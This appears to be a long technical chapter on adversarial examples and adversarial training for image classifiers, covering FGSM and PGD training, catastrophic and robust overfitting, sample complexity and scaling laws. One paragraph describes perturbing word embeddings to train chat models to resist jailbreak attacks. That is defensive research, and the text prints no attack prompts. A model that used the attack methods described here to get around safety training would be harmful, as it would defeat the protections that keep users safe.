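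At very small perturbation budgets, a sizeable share of successful attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were bugs. Above a certain budget, most successful attacks altered shared features. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs at small budgets, and on CIFAR-10 an attacker needed a budget of about 32/255 to alter their shared features enough to succeed.

The two kinds of example also behave differently when the image changes. Crawford's team applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. Examples from ordinary PGD kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

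Crawford's score measures agreement between networks of the same design and training, so it would also count as a feature any useless weakness they all share. This matters because even random networks are sensitive to gradient steps. The relabelling experiments are better evidence of usefulness because they test on natural images. They show that some adversarial perturbations carry information that generalises, but Nakkiran's examples show that others carry almost none. The share of each kind depends on the attack, the budget and the network, so no single experiment can show that all adversarial examples have one cause.

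## How does adversarial training reduce the vulnerability?

Designers can use adversarial training to make a network more robust without settling why it is vulnerable. They attack the network while it is learning, using its current weights to alter images, and adjust the weights so that it classifies those images correctly. The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, where the worst perturbation has an exact formula.

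### The exact case

Suppose a classifier separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, using the score w·x + b, where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

Since ζ always increases, the attacker's best strategy is to make the margin as small as possible. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ). Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can lower each term to −ε|wᵢ| by choosing δᵢ = −εy · sign(wᵢ). The margin then falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ|, and the loss becomes

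ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

Adversarial training minimises the average of this expression over the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it in 2014, but their paper gives it as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct only for y = +1. For y = −1, the printed version subtracts ε‖w‖₁, so the attack would lower the classifier's loss instead of raising it.

The sum ‖w‖₁ also appears in L1 weight decay, which keeps weights small by adding λ‖w‖₁ to the loss. In adversarial training the sum is inside ζ, so its effect depends on the margin. With 784 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.25, ε‖w‖₁ is 1.96. The attack raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.28 on an image with a margin of 1, but by only 0.002 on an image with a margin of 8. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.25 would add 1.96 in both cases. Adversarial training therefore puts less pressure on the weights to shrink once the margins are large enough to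 withstand the attack, while weight decay continues to penalise them. A model too simple to fit its training data never reaches such margins, and adversarial training makes it fit even worse.

Weight decay also overestimates what an attacker can do when there are many classes, because it treats each class score as if the attacker could perturb it separately. On MNIST, Goodfellow's team successfully trained maxout networks on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. But when they applied L1 decay to the first layer instead, a coefficient of 0.0025 left training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

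### Training on FGSM examples

A linear classifier cannot be flat around every training image and still give different images different answers. A deep network can, but ordinary training does not require it to. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained a maxout network on the objective

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y),

which gives equal weight to each image and its FGSM version. They recomputed the FGSM examples as the weights changed. The equal weighting was their first guess, and they did not try any other.

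Where the loss is nearly linear, the second term is roughly half the sum of two parts: the ordinary loss, and ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Reducing this term therefore tends to shrink the input gradient, whose size closely tracked vulnerability in experiments by Simon-Gabriel's team.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network still misclassified an example, its average confidence was 81.4%. FGSM examples made for an ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made for the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. All these attacks used a single step, so the results don't show how the network would have performed against PGD, which uses many.

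Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. In the linear example, for an image with a margin of 1, the average loss over many noisy copies is only about 0.0005 higher than on the clean image, whereas the attack raises the loss by 0.97. Noise training therefore does almost nothing to adjust the weights to remove the weakness. Goodfellow's team describes adversarial training as a search among the noisy versions of an image for the few that are hard to classify.

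### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues (2017) stated the goal as a single optimisation problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the designer's. If the inner maximum for some image is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the right class has a probability above one half everywhere within the budget, so that image has no adversarial example. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry's team approximated it with PGD. The training loop is:

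1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, pick a random starting point within the budget and run PGD against the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, treating the perturbations as fixed.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient.
5. Discard the perturbations and repeat with the next batch.

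Unlike the 2014 objective, this loop trains only on perturbed images. Mądry's team did not restart PGD several times per image, because each image gets a new starting point whenever it comes up again.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for two sizes of network at a budget of 8/255. The wide network's layers are ten times as wide as the narrow one's.

| Network | Trained on | Unperturbed | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
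|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Original images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Original images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under PGD attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, which Mądry's team called significant but far from satisfactory. Attacks made without access to the network's weights were much less effective. The PGD-trained network had 86.0% accuracy on PGD examples made for a normally trained copy and 64.2% on examples made for a second PGD-trained copy.

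### Does each update reduce the worst-case loss?

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the attacker's best perturbation changes with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted this as a drawback of FGSM training, since gradient descent cannot anticipate how the attack will respond to new weights. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about the gradient of a maximum. Let φ(θ) be the largest loss within the budget. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

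∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ J(θ, x + δ*, y).

The attacker's response can be ignored here because a very small change in the weights changes φ and the loss at δ* by the same amount.

Neural networks don't meet all of the theorem's conditions. ReLU units create points where the slope of the loss changes abruptly, though Mądry's team argue that training will almost never land exactly on one. PGD may also stop at a local maximum. The update then lowers the loss on the example PGD found, but an example with higher loss may remain elsewhere within the budget.

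A more serious problem arises when several perturbations attain the maximum. Mądry's team claimed that the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers φ, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this. Cevher's talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a small counterexample. Let the loss be wδ, with one weight w and δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0, every δ attains the maximum. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update moves w below zero, which raises |w|.

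In this example w = 0 was already the best value, but an update can also fail when improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations tie, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of −0.1 × (1, 2) lowers the first loss by 0.5 but raises the second, and therefore the worst-case loss, by 0.3. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step of −0.1 × (1, 0) lowers both losses by 0.1. Latorre's team proposed combining gradients from several adversarial examples in a similar way. Near-ties are probably common in practice, because PGD runs from different starting points reach different perturbations with nearly the same loss.

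On CIFAR-10, the combined gradient increased robustness faster early in training, but ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step between layers. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this.

The choice of loss weakens the justification further. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) points out that the perturbation with the highest loss need not cause an error. With ten classes, one perturbation might leave the right class with a probability of 0.11 and every other class with less, which gives a loss of 2.2 and no error. Another might give the right class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, which gives a loss of 0.71 and an error. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example.

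The average worst-case loss divided by log 2 is always an upper limit on robust error, but the limit is uninformative when that loss is above 0.69. Robey's team therefore slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that the usual objective gives no guarantee of robustness. They propose that the attacker should instead maximise a wrong class's lead over the right one, while the designer still minimises the usual loss. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this gave comparable robustness and avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as training continues.

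Adversarial training is not guaranteed to converge in general. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating between the best attack and the best response to it may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although a robust solution exists. Mianjy and Arora proved convergence for two-layer networks in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, using a modified attack loss and linearly separable data. The main evidence for large networks is still experimental. In the runs by Mądry's team, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

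### Capacity, and what robust networks learn

A robust classifier has to separate boxes of altered images rather than single points, which can require a much more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a very small convolutional network and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples, although they learned the task well when trained on ordinary images. As the networks grew, the worst-case loss fell. On CIFAR-10, the wide PGD-trained network was 7.9 points more accurate than the narrow one on unperturbed images, but only 2.1 points more accurate under PGD.

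The first layer of the robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel value x, which confirms that the network applies a brightness threshold. The network was also biased against predicting some classes, perhaps because those classes are easier to attack. These features alone were not enough to make a network robust. When Mądry's team built them into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made the networks misclassify every test image.

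### Catastrophic overfitting

In the CIFAR-10 table, both networks trained on FGSM examples were more accurate on FGSM examples than on unperturbed images, but had 0.0% accuracy under PGD. Researchers call the higher accuracy on FGSM examples label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbations, and their range is so restricted that a network can learn to recognise them.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a network trained with FGSM can be reasonably robust for a while, then suddenly drop to 0% accuracy under PGD, even on its training images. The drop happens within a couple of epochs (passes through the training set). They called this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which the network stays robust on its training images.

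Wong's team showed that small changes to FGSM training could prevent the collapse. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, measured against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The last row is for training with seven-step PGD.

| Starting point | Step size | Unperturbed | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 minutes |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 minutes |
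| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 minutes |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 minutes |
| PGD training | several steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 minutes |

They also checked for the collapse at the end of each epoch by attacking one batch of training images with five steps of PGD, and stopped training if accuracy had suddenly dropped. Stopping early preserved 38.86% robust accuracy for the network in the first row.

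Wong and colleagues claim that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training, but their table shows a difference of 4.6 points. On a small MNIST network, they used an exact verification method, which proves for each image whether an adversarial example exists. At ε = 0.1, the proven robust accuracy was almost the same, 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training, so hidden gradients cannot explain the result.

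Wong's team suggested that plain FGSM fails because it moves every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never sees smaller changes. When they ran PGD against collapsed networks, the successful perturbations did tend to lie between the original image and the edge of the budget. But *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that PGD training modified to work without these smaller changes reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for the standard version. Its alternative explanation is that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate.

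Arithmetic supports this. Suppose a pixel starts at a random point between −ε and ε from its original value, moves by ε and is then clipped to stay within ε of that value. Its typical (root-mean-square) change is 0.82ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. With a step of 1.25ε, the typical change is 0.89ε. With a step of 2ε, every pixel ends exactly ε from its original value, wherever it started. The table shows that training collapsed again at this step size.

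If training continues long enough, a random start only delays the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start postponed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found that it fails at larger budgets. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that successful training depends on recovering from a collapse. In its experiments, FGSM training without a random start stayed robust in the long run when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse, while the random-start method failed after about 15,000 batches.

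*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several later remedies:

- GradAlign adds a term to the loss that keeps the input gradients at the clean and perturbed images similar, so that a single step remains a good guide.
- N-FGSM starts from stronger noise and leaves out the projection back into the budget.
- FGSM-SDI learns a starting perturbation for each image.
- FGSM-MEP chooses the starting point using perturbations from earlier epochs.

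According to the review, such methods do not adequately explain the collapse. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links it to "abnormal" examples, which fail to mislead the network even though the attack step has altered them. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, random-start FGSM training collapsed in the ninth epoch. Training on abnormal examples distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them, and Lin found that suppressing them prevented the collapse. He also traces the collapse to shortcuts that let a network correctly classify examples from single-step attacks without becoming robust, and he disrupts these shortcuts by perturbing the weights during training.

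### What does it cost?

Ordinary training sends each image forward and backward through the network once per epoch. Seven steps of PGD add seven more passes, so an epoch takes about eight times as long. FGSM training takes about twice as long because it adds one pass.

Wong and colleagues measured how long three kinds of adversarial training took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Seven-step PGD training needed ten epochs of 105 seconds each, and FGSM training needed 15 epochs of 25 seconds. "Free" adversarial training, a method from 2019, needed 80 epochs of 13 seconds. It computes the gradients for the input and the weights in the same backward pass, so an epoch takes about as much computation as in ordinary training, but it repeats each batch several times to build up the perturbation. In total, FGSM training took 6.3 minutes and the other two took about 17.5 minutes each.

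All three methods used lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, both of which speed up ordinary training too. On the same hardware, the original code from Mądry's team took 83 hours, though for a different network. On ImageNet, FGSM training took 12 hours on four graphics cards and reached robust accuracy of 43.4% at a budget of 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255.

### What adversarial training does not guarantee

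Adversarial training targets one norm and one budget. Training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers changes of at most 8 levels per pixel, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can change a few pixels by far more. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) limits its claim of good robustness to the kind of perturbation used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, kept good accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 4.5, which can confuse people too. But the thresholds in the network's first layer flatten the gradient, so PGD may have missed many adversarial examples.

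Robustness can also disappear just beyond the training budget. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once ε rose slightly above 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell gradually as ε grew.

Adversarial training also does not guarantee that a network will resist attacks that nobody has tried. AutoAttack found slightly more errors in Mądry's CIFAR-10 network than earlier attacks did, and a stronger attack might find even more.

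### An algorithm with a proof

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give a learning algorithm that does have such a proof, though only for idealised data. They measure robustness by the share of inputs within an ℓ2 distance r of the classifier's decision boundary. A classifier belongs to their class K if this share is at most Kr for every r. For example, the share is about 0.8r in any number of dimensions for normally distributed inputs and a flat boundary through the centre.

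Earlier algorithms could find a classifier nearly as accurate as the best one in class K, but the boundary of the classifier they found might lie close to a large share of inputs. Lange's team proved that an algorithm can achieve both accuracy and robustness if the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. For any chosen τ, the classifier it returns has an error rate at most τ above that of the best one in class K. The share of inputs within r of the returned classifier's boundary is at most a constant times Kr. The guarantee holds for any pattern of labels and covers every attack of ℓ2 size r.

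The algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels and turns it into a classifier by applying a threshold. To make the classifier robust, it would have to limit how much the polynomial can vary within r of a typical input. Computing that variation exactly is NP-hard, so Lange and colleagues add an extra variable, a, and fit a polynomial Q(x, a) that satisfies, as nearly as possible,

‖∇ₓQ‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Under this condition, Q rises at least as fast with a as it can change with x. Raising a by r therefore increases Q at least as much as any input change of size r can, so Q(x, r) is at least as large as Q(x + δ, 0) for every allowed δ. By the same reasoning, Q(x, −r) is a lower limit. The algorithm can keep the difference between the two limits small without searching for an attack.

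This is far from a practical method for photographs, which are not normally distributed. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the running time is d raised to the power K²/τ² + K⁴r²/τ⁴. With K = 1, τ = 0.1 and a very small r, this power is about 100, so learning from CIFAR images, which have 3,072 values each, would take more than 10³⁰⁰ operations. Known lower bounds suggest that a broad family of algorithms cannot learn over the whole of class K much faster, even without the robustness requirement.

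### Perturbing word embeddings

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). An attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel, and searching for a harmful sequence of tokens is slow. But the model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a gradient step can change slightly. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues used these small changes, called continuous perturbations, to train chat models to keep refusing harmful requests. They combined this with ordinary training to keep the models useful. Their method took much less computation than generating attacks in text, and it also made the models more resistant to text attacks. Related methods perturb the model's inner layers or combine continuous perturbations with text attacks. A perturbed embedding usually matches no actual token, so resistance to such perturbations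 doesn't guarantee resistance to every text an attacker could write. Researchers also need to choose the size of the perturbation carefully, because a network can make a fixed perturbation harmless by enlarging the numbers it is added to, as Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 when they perturbed the hidden layers of image classifiers.

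## Why is robustness lower on new images, and how far do more data and larger models help?

Schmidt and colleagues found that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was far less robust on test images than on training images. They suspected that 50,000 training images may be enough for ordinary classification but too few for robust classification.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

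Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a difference exists in a simple statistical model. The model has two classes, one with average θ, a list of d numbers with a typical size of 1, and the other with average −θ. Each example is its class's average plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every entry. The noise may be several times larger than the signal in any single entry, but a classifier can still identify the class by combining all d entries.

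A learner with only one example, x, and its label, y = +1 or −1, can use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. Schmidt's team proved that this classifier almost always has an ordinary error of at most 1% if σ is no larger than a certain constant times d^(1/4).

Suppose d = 3,072, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 3.7, which is half of d^(1/4). The weights learned from one example are then mostly noise. But on a new example, the signal adds 3,072 to the right class's score and the noise typically moves the score by only about 800, so the classifier is wrong on about one example in 10,000.

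An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁. Noise makes the weights large, with an average size of about 3.1, so an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the score by about 4,700 and the classifier is wrong on about 98% of examples. If the learner instead averages yx over ten examples, much of the noise cancels and the weights' average size falls to about 1.26. The same attack then lowers the score by about 1,900, and the classifier is wrong on only about 0.02% of examples.

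In general, apart from constant factors, the number of examples needed for a low robust error lies between

ε²√d / log d and ε²√d,

as long as ε is neither very small nor too large. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning method of any kind can get its robust error much below 50%, which a classifier could achieve by always giving the same answer. For a fixed budget, the requirement therefore grows at least as fast as √d/log d, which is about 7 when d = 3,072. Because the constants are unknown, this figure shows how the requirement grows with dimension and doesn't predict how many photographs a network needs.

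The proof of the lower limit draws each entry of θ from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a vector z with entries of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). The attacker subtracts z from each new example of class +1 and adds it to each new example of class −1. Given what the learner knows, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so it can only guess. The attack is allowed if no entry of z exceeds ε in absolute value. The largest of d normal numbers is about √(2 log d) times their typical size, so the attack works until n reaches roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d). Setting σ² proportional to √d gives the limit in the theorem.

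The attacker needs only one perturbation for each class, and it works against any classifier learned from the same examples. Adversarial examples in this model therefore transfer between classifiers of any design.

The result depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every pixel is either +1 or −1 and matches a template for its class slightly more than half the time. In this model too, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, and a linear classifier needs many more for robust accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it can be robust after a single example.

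The researchers then trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. The networks needed considerably more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without an attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. Adding a fixed rounding layer to the MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness, in line with the binary model, but a similar layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

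These experiments support the claim that robust learning needs more data, but they don't show how much more CIFAR-10 would need. No method at the time exceeded 50% robust accuracy there, so the researchers could not observe where the curve levels off. The theory can't give the amount either, because it assumes independent noise in every pixel, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are closely related.

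### Robust overfitting

Longer training on a fixed set of images can reduce robustness on new images, an effect that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's team and measured robust error throughout training. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling.

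Robust overfitting is unusual in deep learning. Designers normally train a network for as long as they can, because its test performance tends to keep improving gradually even after it fits every training image. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on four datasets and under both norms. In the table, the final error is an average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
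|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. With early stopping, ordinary PGD training matched newer methods that had seemed better. One of them was TRADES, a 2019 method that balances ordinary error against robust error and had a published robust error of 43.4%. When Rice's team trained a network with TRADES, its robust error was 44.1% at the best epoch and 50.6% at the end of training. Much of the apparent progress since Mądry's work had therefore come from early stopping.

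The 43.2% figure is probably slightly too low, because the researchers used the test images to choose the best epoch. A designer would have to use separate validation images. The comparison with TRADES is still fair, since both methods had the same advantage.

Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the error curve smoother, but the error still rose, and its lowest point was always higher than with sudden cuts. Larger networks also overfitted. Rice and colleagues tried penalising large weights, covering part of each image (cutout), and blending pairs of images and their labels (mixup), but none of these was significantly better than early stopping. The exception was training with additional unlabelled images, which gave a lower robust error at some epochs, although the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

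### Why does robustness fail to carry over?

Early stopping limits robust overfitting but doesn't explain it. One proposed cause is the sign function in PGD. If replacing one training image and retraining the network gives almost the same weights, no single image had much influence, and the network should do about as well on new images as on its training images. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, applied this idea to adversarial training, where changing the weights also changes the training examples. The sign function makes these examples very sensitive to the weights. If a small weight update moves one entry of the input gradient from 0.0001 to −0.0001, the corresponding pixel's step reverses from +α to −α.

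To test the explanation, Tian and Mao replaced the sign of each gradient entry g with tanh(γg), a smooth function that approaches the sign as γ grows. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting appeared with γ = 100,000 but not with γ = 10, and lower values of γ gave smaller generalisation gaps. But networks trained with low γ were still vulnerable to ordinary PGD, even on their training images.

A smaller gap achieved this way is of little use. The experiment also weakens the attack, so training may have become closer to ordinary training. For a gradient entry of 0.001, tanh(10g) gives a step 1% as large as the sign function's. Tian and Mao's theoretical limit on the gap gives little guidance about real networks, because in the general case it grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of the number of weight updates.

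Another approach asks how flexible a family of networks is. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the losses of some network in the family can match a random pattern of +1s and −1s assigned to the training images. A family that can match any pattern can memorise its training set, so a low training error says little about new images. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, found the first upper limit on this quantity for deep networks under attack. For a fully connected network with l layers and a width of h, the limit is proportional to

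(B + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁M₂…M_l / √n,

where B is the largest size of an input, n is the number of training images, and M₁ to M_l are limits on the sizes of the layers' weight matrices.

Earlier proofs worked through a network one layer at a time with a fixed set of inputs. Under attack, the inputs vary because the worst perturbation depends on the weights of every layer. Xiao's team solved this problem by constructing intermediate adversarial examples that can replace the fixed inputs at each layer.

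With pixel values from 0 to 1, B = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, and an attack budget of 8/255 raises the limit in the formula by only about 3%. If the formula reflects what happens in practice, most of the extra gap must come from the larger weights a network needs to fit perturbed images. Consistent with this, Xiao and colleagues found that networks with larger weights tended to have larger robust generalisation gaps. But the limit is far too high to guarantee anything about a real network. With ten layers and a weight limit of 3 per layer, the product of the weight limits is 59,049, whereas √n for CIFAR-10 is 224.

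Neither approach explains why overfitting starts when the learning rate falls. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, addressed this by tracking the average and spread of the weights through training. Their limit on robust error changes during training, depending on the learning rate, the randomness of each batch of images, and how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Their analysis also suggests that adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as its inputs, reduces the gap by suppressing the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Xu and Zhang add that penalising this curvature too strongly can make training less effective.

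Overfitting isn't always harmful, even under attack. In benign overfitting, a network fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved that this can happen in a simplified vision transformer. Each of their artificial images consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal, μ, that identifies the class, and the others contain only noise. If the signal is strong enough for the number of training images, adversarial training brings the robust training loss close to zero, and robust test error is at most

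exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖₂)²),

where C is a constant, d is the dimension of a patch, SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, and τ is the perturbation budget for each patch. If τ is half the length of the signal, the exponent is a quarter of its value without an attack. An upper limit of 0.03% on ordinary error would then become an upper limit of about 13.5% on robust error.

The proof requires d to be larger than the square of the number of training images, or about 2.5 billion for 50,000 images, but a whole CIFAR image has only 3,072 values. Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with their theory, but the rising error in the table above shows that overfitting to real photographs is often not benign.

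### Does smooth fitting require a larger network?

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness relates a network's size to how smoothly it can fit its training data. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, so small perturbations have little effect when the constant is small. A network needs roughly n weights to fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for noisy data that satisfy an isoperimetric condition, it needs about nd weights to fit them with a small Lipschitz constant, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million. This may overstate the requirement for photographs, which vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

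The law shows that a network below a certain size can't fit noisy data smoothly, but not that a larger network will be smooth. It also concerns the training data, so it leaves open whether robustness carries over to new images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) connects the two for networks that predict a number. Let v be the variance of the noise in the labels, t the average squared error on unperturbed training data, L the Lipschitz constant and ρ the ℓ2 budget. As long as √t + Lρ is smaller than √v, the robust generalisation gap is at least

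v − (√t + Lρ)².

No function can have an average squared error below v on new data, because it can't predict the noise. A smooth function that fits the noise in its training labels has an error below v on the training data, even under attack, so there must be a gap between its errors on training data and new data. For example, if v = 0.04, t = 0 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.03.

This lower limit is highest when ρ is zero, so it comes from fitting noisy labels rather than from the attack, and it can't explain why robust gaps are so much larger than ordinary ones. *Does Order Matter* also derives a minimum Lipschitz constant that grows as n^(1/d). With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, that factor is only 1.004, so the result barely constrains image models unless the effective dimension of images is much lower. A finer analysis, restricted to functions with low error, gives a minimum that depends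 on the budget.

### Unlabelled and generated images

If the gap comes from a shortage of data, more images should reduce it, and they may not need human labels. In the two-class example above, a classifier learned from one labelled example is correct about 9,999 times in 10,000 on unperturbed data. It could label nine more examples almost perfectly, and training on all ten could then produce a robust classifier. Real photographs are harder to label automatically, but the same reasoning applies if accuracy on unperturbed images is already high. Rice and colleagues cite three groups, including one led by Carmon, that in 2019 improved robust generalisation with unlabelled images.

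Researchers later replaced the unlabelled photographs with images from generative models, and by 2023 they were training CIFAR-10 networks on as many as 50 million of these, a thousand times the size of the original training set. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports results for two such networks under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Wang's team reached 70.69% robust accuracy, and Peng's team raised this to 71.07% by changing the network's design. By comparison, the network from Mądry's team scores 44.04%.

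Generated images help even though a generator trained on the original photographs has no other source of information about the classes. A likely reason is that they make memorisation harder. A network trained on 50,000 photographs processes each one hundreds of times and can learn to resist attacks on that particular image, whereas with enough generated images it seldom processes the same one twice.

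Early results with extra data are consistent with this. According to Xiao and colleagues, the gap on CIFAR-10 fell from about 50 points to about 20. More than half of that reduction came from a drop in robust training accuracy, from nearly 100% to around 80%. Robust test accuracy, which is what matters to a user, rose by about 13 points, from 47% to around 60%.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

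Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the size of the network and the number and quality of its training images. They trained eight networks, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. With very few exceptions, each network saw each image only once. They then fitted the test loss to the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

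where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

To include image quality, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. They multiplied B and E by separate powers of (1 + FID), so that poorer images make additional data less useful and raise the final loss. In one fit, E was 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a hypothetical generator with an FID of zero. The formula also predicted the results for two sets of images that the team had left out of the fit.

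A designer can use the formula to divide a fixed amount of computation between the network and the data. Training computation is proportional to N × D, and it is best to increase both at nearly the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times larger and the training set about 11 times larger. By this standard, the network from Wang's team was too large for its training set. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson's team trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and reached 71.59% robust accuracy.

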